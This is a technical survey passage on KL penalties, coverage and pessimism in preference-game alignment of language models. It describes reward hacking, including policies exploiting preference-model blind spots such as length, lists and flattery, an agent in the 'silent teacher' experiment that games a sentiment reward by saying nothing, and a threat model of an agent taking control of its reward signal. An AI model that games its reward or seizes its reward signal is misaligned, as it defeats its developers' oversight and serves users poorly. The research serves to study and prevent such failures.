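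Bounding each comparison also has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose incentive to account for very large gains or losses would disappear if its rewards were clipped. Win rates have the same defect. Suppose that 99% of the time a policy gives an answer slightly better than π_ref's, which 60% of people prefer, and 1% of the time it gives a ruinous answer that nobody prefers. It wins 59.4% of comparisons, and the game rewards it for that win rate. A Bradley–Terry reward would not easily correct this. To cancel the gain from the better answers, the ruinous answer's reward would have to be about 40 below that of π_ref's answer. That corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁷ to one, which no set of human comparisons could establish.

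### How the penalty affects true reward

The best-known measurements of how the KL penalty affects true reward come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

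The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d · (u − v · log d), with d = √KL(π, π_ref),

where u and v are fitted constants that depend on the reward model. By this formula, the whole gain is gone when the divergence reaches e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the curve, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly did better than chance.

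Most of these runs used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence on the same curve, so its effect on the gold score resembled stopping early. The penalty did raise the small reward model's score at a given divergence, as the theory predicts, because the exponentially reweighted policy has the highest learned reward of any policy at its divergence from π_ref. The gold score did not measurably improve, so the gap between the two scores widened.

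Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how fast the policy changes from one update to the next, which acts as another penalty. If the result holds more generally, changing β only moves the policy to a different point on the same curve. A badly chosen β is then as harmful as stopping at the wrong time, and a developer needs evidence about true preferences to find the peak.

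They also found that the amount of exploitation at a given divergence depends on the optimization method. Drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward moves a policy log n − (n − 1)/n nats from π_ref, which is only about 10 nats for n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from π_ref before reaching the same point of over-optimization. A limit in nats that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose for another, and there is no reason to assume that a limit measured for RLHF carries over to a preference game.

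*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted the relation between KL divergence and win rate with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not stop over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

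Kwa and colleagues find the over-optimization reported by Gao and colleagues puzzling, because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause it and the open reward models that Kwa's team tested look light-tailed. They attribute it to errors that depend on utility, as when pushing a policy toward high errors also activates features that people dislike. They also allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might differ from the open ones.

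*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) attributes over-optimization in DPO to its unbounded implicit reward, which can dominate the KL term. It states that IPO resolves the issue because preferences are bounded. This claim is too strong in general, because a policy trained on bounded payoffs with a weak KL penalty still moves towards responses that the preference model overrates.

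### When people disagree

A scalar reward can fail even when every comparison is recorded correctly, because it combines different people's preferences into one ranking. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss as distortion, which is the highest average utility any policy could reach within a given KL divergence of π_ref, divided by the average utility of the trained policy. They take the worst case over all populations, reference policies and KL limits. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

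For the preference game, distortion is the inverse of the fraction in the previous section. It is about b/2 when b is large, where b again measures how strongly people's choices follow their utilities. If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, b is 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34.

The proof bounds the S-shaped function σ between two straight lines for utilities between 0 and 1, so a bound on win rates gives a bound on average utilities. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. The upper line then implies that the equilibrium policy's average utility cannot be too far below the highest one.

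RLHF has no such guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at least about b and at most of order b², but with a limit it can grow exponentially in b. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a small minority loves a response that everyone else finds worthless. The table shows their example for b = 5 and a minority of 3%.

| Response | Utility for the 97% | Utility for the 3% | Average utility | Chance of beating y₃ |
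|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| y₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| y₃ | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | 50% |

Suppose y₃ appears in the comparison data about 150 times as often as either of the others. Nearly everything the reward model learns about y₁ and y₂ comes from their comparisons with y₃. Both nearly always lose to y₃, but y₂ wins slightly more often because of the minority who strongly prefer it, so it gets the higher reward. People prefer y₁ to y₂ 71% of the time when they compare the two directly, but such comparisons are too rare to affect the ranking.

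Suppose the reference policy chooses y₁ and y₂ almost half the time each and y₃ almost never, and the KL divergence from it is limited to log 2 ≈ 0.7 nats. The trained policy can't give y₃ much probability, but it can choose freely between the other two. RLHF puts nearly all its probability on y₂, for an average utility of about 0.03. The game uses the direct comparison between y₁ and y₂ and chooses y₁, for an average utility of about 0.19. The ratio of the two utilities is 6.5, and it rises to 500 for b = 10 and a minority of 0.02%, where the game's distortion is at most 5.

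The example is deliberately extreme, since it needs a response that dominates the comparison data but that the reference policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy. If annotators see pairs of responses that were not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF is unbounded, even for a fixed b.

Reward models can misrepresent sound data in other ways too. Halpern and colleagues describe a result about rewards that are linear in fixed features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a network. Such a reward can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator, because fitting other pairs better can mean getting that pair wrong. They also report that adding near-copies of a response to the data can change the rewards of unrelated responses. Exact copies don't affect the equilibrium of the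 unregularized game, but approximate copies can change it, however close they are to the original.

The distortion guarantee assumes that the game uses the right win rates. Gölz and colleagues study one prompt at a time and explicitly set aside the problem of inferring preferences on one prompt from similar ones, which is where much of a preference model's error arises. Their proof does show what an error would cost. Suppose that P̂ overstates the trained policy's win rate against the best policy within its distance of π_ref by E. The trained policy then wins at least 1/2 − E of the true comparisons, and the same argument gives

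average utility ≥ (highest average utility within that distance)/distortion − 4E/b.

The guaranteed utility is at most 0.43 before any overstatement. With b = 4.6, an overstatement of 5 points lowers it by 0.04. An overstatement of 50 points, which a blind spot can produce, lowers it by 0.43, so no guarantee remains.

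## What can be guaranteed when the preference model is learned from limited data?

With enough comparisons of the right kinds, training on a learned preference model P̂ produces a policy close to the regularized equilibrium of the true game, and the KL penalty can reduce the number of comparisons needed. But finding this equilibrium requires more kinds of comparison than maximizing a reward does, and the data for a language model probably lack many of them.

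### Which comparisons the data must cover

Coverage describes how well the comparison data represent the responses that a policy produces. Zhang and colleagues measure it pair by pair. Let P₁ and P₂ be any two preference models that training could produce. The coverage factor of a pair (y, y') is the largest possible value of

( P₁(y ≻ y') − P₂(y ≻ y') )² / ( average squared difference between P₁ and P₂ on the data ).

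If the factor is small, two models that agree on the data must also nearly agree on this pair. The factor depends on how the models generalize as well as on which responses the annotators saw, so the data can cover a pair that nobody compared.

In reward maximization, the data only need to cover the best policy. A cautious developer can give each response the lowest reward consistent with the data. Unfamiliar responses then get low scores, while the best policy keeps its high score because the data are enough to estimate its reward accurately.

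This doesn't work in a game, because a policy is an equilibrium only if no rival beats it, and a rival may use responses that are missing from the data. Suppose that y₁ always beats y₂ in the data and that no comparison includes y₃. If people always prefer y₁ to y₃, the unregularized equilibrium is to always answer y₁. If they always prefer y₃ to both y₁ and y₂, the equilibrium is to always answer y₃. The data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can be right in both.

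The data must therefore cover the equilibrium policy π* against every rival. Researchers call this unilateral coverage, because only one player departs from the equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Cui and Du that learning a two-player zero-sum game from a fixed dataset requires this coverage. C_u is the average coverage factor when π* plays the rival that makes this average largest.

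C_u is very large in the earlier blind-spot example. The true preference P and the faulty P̂ differ by 1 whenever a response from the class g is compared with an ordinary one, but their average squared difference on pairs from the reference policy π_ref is only about 2q. If training could produce either model, C_u is at least about 1/(2q), which is 500,000 when q is one in a million.

### Pessimism

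Ye and colleagues handle poorly covered responses with pessimism, which means judging a policy by the worst case the data allow. Their algorithm fits a preference model P̂ to the data and keeps every candidate model whose predictions on the data are close to those of P̂. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across all rival policies and all remaining models.

Let v(π) be the worst-case payoff of π after penalties, and let π̂ be the policy the algorithm picks, which maximizes v. If P is among the candidates, the true worst case of π̂ is at least v(π̂), which is at least v(π*). And v(π*) can fall below 1/2 by at most the amount that some candidate underrates π* against one particular rival. So the only errors that matter are in comparisons between π* and that rival. The proof uses unilateral coverage because the rival isn't known in advance.

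With N candidate models before any data and a failure probability of δ, Ye and colleagues prove that no rival gains more over a draw, after penalties, than

4 · √( 2 · log(N/δ) · C_u / n ),

where n is the number of comparisons. (Their version of C_u is slightly different and never larger.) Halving this bound takes four times as much data. If log(N/δ) is 100 and C_u is 1, a bound of 10 percentage points takes 320,000 comparisons. With the blind spot's C_u of 500,000, it takes 160 billion.

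### A faster rate from the KL penalty

Zhang and colleagues drop the pessimism. They fit P̂ by least squares and compute the regularized equilibrium π̂ of the resulting game, as if P̂ were correct. Their error bound shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The argument starts from the stability of the equilibrium. Let e be the largest value of |E(y, π*)|, the size of response y's average error against π*, over all responses, and let D be the sum of |π̂(y) − π*(y)| over all responses. As shown earlier, D is at most e/τ.

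The best rival's gain against π̂ in the true game can be split into two parts. One part is what π* gains against π̂, which is τ · KL(π̂, π*) by Kang's identity. Both π̂ and π* have the exponential form, with exponents P̂(y ≻ π̂)/τ and P(y ≻ π*)/τ respectively. Changing the opponent from π* to π̂ changes a win rate by at most D/2, and replacing P with P̂ against π* changes it by at most e, so the exponents differ by at most (D/2 + e)/τ. Since policies whose exponents differ by at most d have a KL divergence of at most d²/2, this part of the gain is at most (D/2 + e)²/(2τ).

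The other part is how much more the best reply to π̂ gains against π̂ than π* does. Best replies change smoothly with the opponent's policy, π* is the best reply to itself, and π̂ is close to π*, so the best reply to π̂ is also close to π*. The exponents of these two policies differ by at most D/(2τ), so this part is at most D²/(8τ).

Substituting D ≤ e/τ and adding the parts gives a total gain of at most

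e² · [ 1/(2τ) + 1/(2τ²) + 1/(4τ³) ].

The 1/n rate comes from the square. Averaged over prompts, e² is at most C_u times the mean squared error on the data, and least squares reduces that error roughly in proportion to log(N/δ)/n. Zhang and colleagues state the final bound as being of order

( 1/τ + 1/τ³ ) · C_u · log(N/δ) / n.

The bound depends heavily on the penalty strength. The table gives the factor that multiplies e² and the largest e for which the bound guarantees that no rival gains more than 5 percentage points.

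| τ | Factor multiplying e² | Largest e for a gain of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 20 points |
| 0.1 | 305 | 1.3 points |
| 0.05 | 2,210 | 0.5 points |
| 0.008 | 496,000 | 0.03 points |

The earlier bound of ε²/(2τ) has no cubic term because it assumes that every comparison is accurate to within ε. Here only comparisons with π* need to be accurate, but the trained policy plays against π̂, and the extra terms account for the difference.

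With a weak penalty, the faster rate helps only when there is a lot of data. Suppose again that log(N/δ) is 100 and C_u is 1, and that the mean squared error on the data is exactly log(N/δ)/n. At τ = 0.1, a bound of 10 points requires about 300,000 comparisons with or without pessimism, while a bound of 1 point requires 32 million with pessimism and only 3 million without. At τ = 0.008, a bound of 1 point requires 5 billion comparisons without pessimism but still 32 million with it, because the pessimistic bound does not depend on τ.

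Zhang and colleagues also analyze a version that approaches the equilibrium of the estimated game through self-play. After T exact updates, this approximation adds at most 24/(τ√(T + 1)) to the two players' combined shortfall. At τ = 0.1, this limit falls below 5 points after about 23 million updates.

These rates apply to the regularized game, so they don't rule out a rival policy that is further from π_ref and would win if its KL penalty were ignored. They also assume that the true preference is among the candidate models. If every candidate overrates flattery, more data will not remove the error. More data also won't help if the annotators are not typical of the people the model serves. Ye and colleagues mention this risk and add that annotators make mistakes when they lack time or attention.

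### Collecting new comparisons

Developers can reduce the coverage problem by collecting comparisons during training, because annotators then see the responses the current policy produces. Theorists measure such online learning by its regret, which is the total shortfall over all rounds of training. *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nayak, Yang and colleagues) proves that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds when the game has a KL penalty. The paper's algorithms use optimism, which means they add a bonus to uncertain payoffs so that the players try the responses with those payoffs.

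The logarithmic bound is inversely proportional to the penalty strength τ. Nayak and colleagues also prove a bound of order √T without the 1/τ factor. Ignoring all other factors, log(T)/τ falls below √T after about 8,000 rounds at τ = 0.1, but only after about 3.6 million at τ = 0.008. In both bounds, the dependence on τ is far milder than the factor e^(1/τ) in the guarantee for greedy sampling, which uses no bonuses.

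### How well data cover a language model's responses

Ye and colleagues doubt that a fixed dataset can provide enough coverage for a language model, because the coverage coefficient is probably extremely large in practice. They cite measurements from an RLHF run in which the average density ratio rose above e²⁵, or about 70 billion. They also considered collecting data with Gemma-7B to train Gemma-2B, a smaller model from the same family. On 15,000 prompts, the average KL divergence between the two was 456 nats.

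The evidence is indirect because density ratios don't measure generalization. A preference model that is accurate about clarity in one set of responses may also be accurate about it in very different ones. But this is least likely to help with a blind spot, where the model generalizes poorly.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, also think that unilateral coverage is unattainable, because preference data contain only a tiny fraction of possible responses. They call KL regularization "a blunt tool" because it measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy, regardless of how uncertain the preference model is about the policy's responses. A weak penalty therefore lets the policy exploit the preference model's errors, while a penalty strong enough to prevent this also blocks improvements that the data clearly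 support.

They also find a fault in the kind of pessimism that Ye and colleagues use. Take the three responses from before, where y₁ always beats y₂ and the data say nothing about y₃, and leave out the KL penalty. If the policy always answers y₁, the worst case is a rival that always answers y₃ and always wins. The policy with the best worst case splits its probability evenly between y₁ and y₃, which guarantees it a win rate of 25%. So caution leads the policy to give a response that nobody has evaluated half the time. If people in fact always prefer y₁ to y₃, always answering y₁ would beat this policy 75% of the time. (Gupta and colleagues give a formula that implies 100%, but y₁ only ties with itself.)

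A KL penalty would weaken the threat because it penalizes the rival for using a rare response. If y₁ is common under π_ref, the threat from y₃ largely disappears once y₃'s reference probability is well below e^(−1/(2τ)). This threshold is 1 in 148 at τ = 0.1, but about 1 in 10²⁷ at τ = 0.008.

The proposed solution, the restricted Nash objective, limits the rival to policies that the data cover well. In the example, the rival can use only y₁ and y₂. The policy may still answer y₃, but doing so would lose in the worst case, so it always answers y₁. As in reward maximization, unfamiliar responses now count against the policy that uses them.

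Suppose the plausible preference models differ by ε₁ on average over pairs from the data. For every rival whose density ratio relative to the data-collecting policy is at most M, Gupta and colleagues guarantee a true win rate of at least

1/2 − 2M · √ε₁.

This guarantee does not require unilateral coverage, and the trained policy can compete with any policy the data cover. But the bound is loose. When ε₁ is one percentage point, it guarantees a win rate of only 30% against the data-collecting policy and 10% against policies with density ratios up to 2.

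### P3O and its experiments

Gupta and colleagues approximate the restricted objective with an algorithm called P3O, which keeps training the preference model along with the policy. Let P' be the preference model during this training, starting from P̂, and let π̄ be a moving average of recent policies. In its simplest form, the objective is

P'(π ≻ π̄) − τ · KL(π, π_ref) − λ · (average KL divergence from P̂ to P' on pairs from the data).

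The policy is optimized to increase this quantity, and the preference model P' to decrease it. The last term penalizes P' heavily for changing its predictions on responses that are common in the data, but only lightly on rare ones. If the policy starts to use rare responses that P̂ overrates, P' can therefore lower their rating with little penalty.

For the blind spot with q = 10⁻⁶, reversing a 99% win for g adds about 4.5 nats per pair, as before, and only about two pairs in a million include exactly one response from g. With λ = 64, the value used for the assistant experiments, the resulting penalty is about 0.0006. The gain from a complete reversal therefore exceeds the penalty once the policy gives g about 0.06 percentage points more often than π̄ does. A real network can't change its rating of a single class so precisely, and it may also lower its rating of rare responses that people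 like.

If π and π̄ are the same, each wins half the time under any preference model, so changing P' does not affect the win rate. P3O's pessimism therefore applies to behavior the policy has recently adopted. The lowered ratings can persist afterwards, because the λ term has little effect on predictions for responses that are rare in the data. P3O's objective is also an upper bound on the one Gupta and colleagues set out to maximize, so the guarantee for the restricted objective does not carry over to P3O.

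They tested P3O on summarizing Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter preference model, and on an assistant task, with 8-billion-parameter models for both. They compared it with DPO; REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximizes a reward model's score; and Nash-EMA, a method from Munos and colleagues for solving the preference game without pessimism. They also tested PRPO, a version of P3O that uses a reward model instead of a preference model. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each method's responses against the reference policy's, with each pair shown in both orders.

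On summarization, P3O and PRPO had higher win rates than all three comparison methods. The comparison methods produced summaries much longer than those in the dataset, while those from P3O and PRPO were close to the average length of the summaries annotators had preferred. REINFORCE produced overly long summaries even though it stayed closer to π_ref in KL divergence than P3O and PRPO did, so a KL penalty would have ranked these policies in the wrong order.

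On the assistant task, responses from REINFORCE and Nash-EMA were 40–50% longer than those from P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly all its responses as lists, and Nash-EMA did so for more than half. In one dialogue, the user only thanks the assistant for a link to photos of the Caspian Sea. P3O's policy replies that it is glad to help, while Nash-EMA's policy starts again with a paragraph about the lake's location, area and depth.

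DPO and REINFORCE needed a strong KL penalty to get their best results. On the assistant task, P3O used a penalty strength of only 10⁻⁵, which gives a KL bound 1/(2τ) of 50,000 nats. A bound this loose cannot explain P3O's resistance to exploitation, which most likely came from the pessimism.

The judge's instructions affected the outcome. For summaries, Gupta and colleagues told Gemini to prefer "very short and high quality summaries", which favours methods that avoid long ones. For the assistant, Nash-EMA did about as well as P3O when Gemini judged helpfulness alone, and P3O won clearly only when they also asked for concise responses. The experiments also didn't test the restriction on rivals. The policy that produced the data was similar to π_ref, so they left out the term that would have pulled the rival towards it.

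They tested that restriction only in small games with three responses, one of which was rare in the data. It helped most when the rare response was bad and almost absent from the data. When the rare response was good, methods without pessimism could do well with little data.

Pessimism can also replace the KL penalty when the reward is scalar. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained policies without the penalty. Policies trained on an ordinary reward model exploited it, but training on a pessimistic one found good policies so far from π_ref in KL divergence that a KL penalty would have excluded them.

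Zhang and colleagues conclude that pessimism is unnecessary, while Gupta and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not enough. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about coverage. Zhang and colleagues assume unilateral coverage and show how quickly a KL penalty lets the policy approach the regularized equilibrium. Gupta and colleagues do not assume this coverage and aim to beat only the rivals that the data cover. Which situation describes language models is still disputed, but for a fixed dataset the evidence favours Gupta and colleagues. Even with good coverage, the theory of Zhang and colleagues would not help at P3O's penalty strength of 10⁻⁵, because the factor multiplying e² would be about 10¹⁴.

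### Optimizing against every model within a set radius

*Robust Nash Alignment*, by Ahmed and colleagues, also optimizes for a worst case, but its set of plausible preference models does not depend on coverage. The adversary can change P̂ only within the limit described earlier, here called ρ, and a change counts equally against ρ whether the data contain thousands of similar pairs or none. In the methods of Ye and Gupta and their colleagues, changes where data are scarce count little or not at all against the limit, so the adversary can correct a blind spot there.

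The worst case is hard to compute because, even for a fixed policy, finding the worst rival and preference model jointly means minimizing a concave function, which is NP-hard in general. Ahmed and colleagues therefore let the adversary exceed the limit ρ for a penalty, which another player adjusts during training. The resulting game has four players (the policy, the rival, the preference model and the penalty), and its value is never higher than the policy's worst-case value.

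The value may still understate the worst case by up to ρ times the smallest allowed Lagrange multiplier. The convergence proof needs that multiplier to be at least 1/(4τ), so the possible gap is at least ρ/(4τ). In one of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, so this is 1, the entire range of a win rate. The gap disappears under a further assumption, but they say that their experiments do not verify any guarantee.

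The first experiment used 60 artificial games with three responses in a cycle. One response beat the next by a margin of only 1.5 to 4 percentage points, and the other two margins were 25 to 40 points. The adversary could easily reverse the first preference but not the others. The baseline was NashMD, which takes P̂ at face value. With ρ = 0.2, its worst-case payoff was 0.032 below the best possible, while the robust policy's was only 0.0014 below. (Here the researchers solved for the worst case exactly, without the four-player method.)

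However, greatly overestimating the errors can be worse than ignoring them, as NashMD does. A policy trained for ρ = 0.4 did worse than NashMD in the worst case on every game when the actual limit on errors was 0.05, and on three quarters of the games when it was 0.1.

In the second experiment, policies chose among eight continuations of film reviews. The preferences came from scoring rules for three imagined groups of annotators, who liked detailed, concise or balanced text. Ahmed and colleagues trained the policies on an equal mixture of the groups, then changed the proportions at random. The robust policy beat or tied NashMD under at least 77% of the new mixtures in every setting. This measure counts a narrow win as much as a large one, so it doesn't show how much the robust policy gained. Training for a larger radius lowered the percentage of wins and ties.

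The third experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts. The preference model was PairRM, which compares two summaries directly. Its preferences formed a cycle in 1.4% of sets of three summaries. Three language models not used in training then judged the robust policy's summaries against NashMD's on 1,000 posts. The table shows how often each judge preferred the robust policy.

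| Training radius ρ | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust policy won in five of the six cases and roughly tied in the other. These results are encouraging because the judges' preferences differ from PairRM's. However, neither radius was better for all three judges, and no people took part.

### Chi-squared penalties

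Another option is to keep a penalty on distance but choose a distance that tracks coverage more closely. The χ² penalty of Huang and colleagues does this, because each player pays τ · (C − 1), where C is the coverage coefficient. The reference policy pays nothing, so the argument behind the KL bound gives

C ≤ 1 + 1/(2τ).

The average error can still lower the true win rate against π_ref by up to √C · ε₂, but the upper bound on √C now grows only as the square root of 1/τ rather than exponentially.

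| τ | Limit on √C, KL penalty | Limit on √C, χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 150 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 3.3 |
| 0.008 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 8.0 |

With an average error of one percentage point and τ = 0.008, errors lower the policy's win rate by at most 8 points under the χ² penalty, while the KL bound guarantees nothing. A developer could plausibly meet this accuracy requirement, unlike the requirements for a weak KL penalty. However, the χ² penalty also holds back rare responses that people actually prefer.

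Even this penalty doesn't protect against every statistical error. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) studies cases in which a poor response looks good by chance because the data contain few comparisons of it. It proves that staying close to the initial model does not provide enough pessimism to prevent this failure in DPO, IPO or χPO, the algorithm that uses the χ² penalty.

The KL and χ² penalties measure distance from π_ref, which may differ from the policy that produced the comparison data. Suppose a class of responses makes up 10% of the reference policy's output, but the data come from another model and include the class in only one comparison, which it happened to win. P̂ might then predict that the class always beats other responses. At τ = 0.036, the class would grow to almost 100% of the output under the KL penalty and to about 72% under the χ² penalty. A pessimistic method would give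 the class a low rating, because a single win is compatible with the class being much worse than the rest.

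## What if the reference policy is flawed or is replaced during training?

The density-ratio bound limits the share of harmful responses only to a multiple of their share under the reference policy π_ref. If their share under π_ref is a thousand times larger than the developer believes, the limit is also a thousand times higher. Some recent methods replace π_ref during training, and each replacement raises the limit by another factor of e^(1/τ).

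### Why an imitation is a weaker anchor than the original

Ideally, a developer would penalize divergence from a policy known to be trustworthy, such as the behaviour of careful human writers. But the developer has only examples of that behaviour, and so uses a model that imitates them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalizing divergence from the imitator can fail even where penalizing divergence from the trusted policy would work.

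An imitator can be a weaker anchor than the trusted policy it copies, partly because KL divergence is not symmetric. Imitation learning minimizes KL(trusted, imitator), which averages over the trusted policy's responses. This divergence is large if the imitator rarely gives responses that the trusted policy often gives, but it barely increases if the imitator occasionally gives responses that the trusted policy never gives. Suppose the trusted policy never gives a response from some class g, and the imitator gives one once in a million times. This adds only a millionth of a nat to the imitator's divergence. If the developer could penalize KL(policy, trusted) directly, any use of g would incur an infinite penalty. With the imitator as the reference, a policy can give responses from g half the time at a divergence of only 6.2 nats.

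More examples help only slowly. By Laplace's rule of succession, an imitator that starts with a uniform prior on g's frequency and is trained on n responses, none of them from g, should give g a probability of 1/(n + 2). If g is also a blind spot of the kind described earlier, it makes up half of the output at τ = 1/(2 log(n + 1)). This value of τ is 0.036 for a million examples and 0.018 for a trillion.

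### The theorem

In new situations, more examples may not help even this much. Cohen and colleagues prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives each a prior weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in the hypothesis's program. The predictor is given a record of trusted people's actions and then serves as the reference policy for an agent that maximizes a utility between 0 and 1.

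Let E be an event that has never happened before. For every hypothesis about how people act, there is a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until E happens and afterwards predicts a policy with near-maximal utility. No data from before E can distinguish the two hypotheses. The second one's program is longer by only Δ, the number of bits needed to describe E, the utility function and how close to the maximum the policy must come, plus a small constant.

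Together, the twins have at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's total weight, so after E the predictor gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. If an agent switches to this policy, its density ratio is at most 2^Δ and its KL divergence is at most Δ · log 2, or about 0.7 nats per bit of Δ.

This limit is the same whatever the trusted people would do after E, however many examples the predictor saw, and however long the agent keeps acting. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so E takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

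The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy can be close to the reference. The danger depends on a further assumption that near-optimal policies are bad. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that gets the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal. They also prove that with a limit on total variation distance instead of KL divergence, only utility-maximizing actions gain probability, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself, so they don't attribute the problem to KL divergence in particular.

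### What carries over to preference games

Bounded payoffs do not avoid the theorem's result, because the theorem's utility is already bounded. The asymmetry of KL divergence and the imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour also apply unchanged to preference games, since they concern only the reference policy.

The penalty does limit which of these behaviours the policy learns. As in the earlier blind-spot example, a behaviour takes over only if its KL divergence from the reference policy is less than about 1/(2τ) nats. At τ = 0.1 this is 5 nats, or about 7 bits, which can specify very little. At τ = 0.008 it is 90 bits, or about 11 characters of text.

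The claim that near-optimal policies are simple fails in a preference game. In the theorem's main application, the agent observes its rewards, so the utility function is a short program that adds them up. In a preference game, the payoff comes from P̂, a neural network that may have billions of parameters. A program that contained P̂ would make Δ so large that the limit would be useless. The argument instead needs the premise that some simple behaviour exploits an error in P̂. This is plausible, because the likely blind spots that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, such as length, lists and flattery, each take only a few words to describe.

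The agent in the theorem can also wait for an unprecedented event. A policy that answers single prompts has no way to wait for one, although a user may give it an unprecedented prompt. The original argument therefore fits better when the "response" is a long series of actions.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. Mixtral served as the reference policy and also wrote the student's side of a conversation, while the agent wrote the teacher's. A separate sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Because a fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, they built a network that could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

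With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Short exchanges leave room for more rewards, and the agent even changed its line spacing to fit more in. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly its whole budget on switching to silence and only partly succeeded. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often with 10 nats and more often with 20, so a low average divergence per token is not reassuring.

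A density ratio of e^10 is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps silent in this way. They infer that the agent was further from the source of the data than from Mixtral. This is a guess, since nobody can measure the agent's distance from the source of the data. The experiment also didn't test whether near-optimal policies are simple in general.

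These KL budgets are relevant to preference games, where the KL bound 1/(2τ) equals 10 nats at τ = 0.05 and 20 nats at τ = 0.025. The incentives differ, however. Silence increased the agent's total reward because rewards added up over many replies, whereas a game that compares whole conversations awards a single win. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared whole transcripts, it chose the untrained model over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. A preference model that made the same judgements would have discouraged silence, and the policy could have exploited only some other error.

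### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted policy and gives each next action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives a response a higher probability than the trusted policy does, so any policy's KL divergence from the trusted policy is at most its KL divergence from the imitator.

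They prove that the true hypothesis stays in the set with high probability and that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, so they have no experiments with it.

A preference game needs one more change, because its policies always answer, while the imitator sometimes asks for help instead. If the imitator's probabilities for complete responses add up to s, the developer must divide them by s to get a proper reference policy. A class of responses with probability q under the trusted policy then makes up at most (q/s) · e^(1/τ) of the equilibrium's output. With a 1% chance of asking for help at each token, s is about 0.7% after 500 tokens, which raises the limit 150-fold, although responses that people would never give still have probability zero.

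### Replacing the reference policy

Some researchers deliberately change the reference policy to reach the unregularized equilibrium. COMAL, a method from Liu and colleagues, solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents the same scheme, developed at about the same time.

To see why it works, let π₀ be the original reference policy, π_k the equilibrium found in round k, and σ an unregularized equilibrium on the support of π₀. Averaging the logarithmic form of the regularized equilibrium over responses from σ gives

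KL(σ, π_(k−1)) − KL(σ, π_k) = KL(π_k, π_(k−1)) + ( P(σ ≻ π_k) − 1/2 )/τ.

Because σ never loses, the last term is at least zero. Each round therefore brings the policy closer to σ, by at least the distance it moved. If a round leaves the policy unchanged, every response ties with it, so the policy is itself an unregularized equilibrium. In the three-response cycle that started from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with τ = 0.1, the divergence KL(σ, π_k) falls from 0.51 to 0.36 nats in the first round and to 0.20 in the second. With a fixed reference policy, it would stay at 0.36.

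This scheme is attractive because τ never has to become small, so existing algorithms can solve each round's game quickly. Liu and colleagues also prove that approximate solutions are enough if each round makes sufficient progress.

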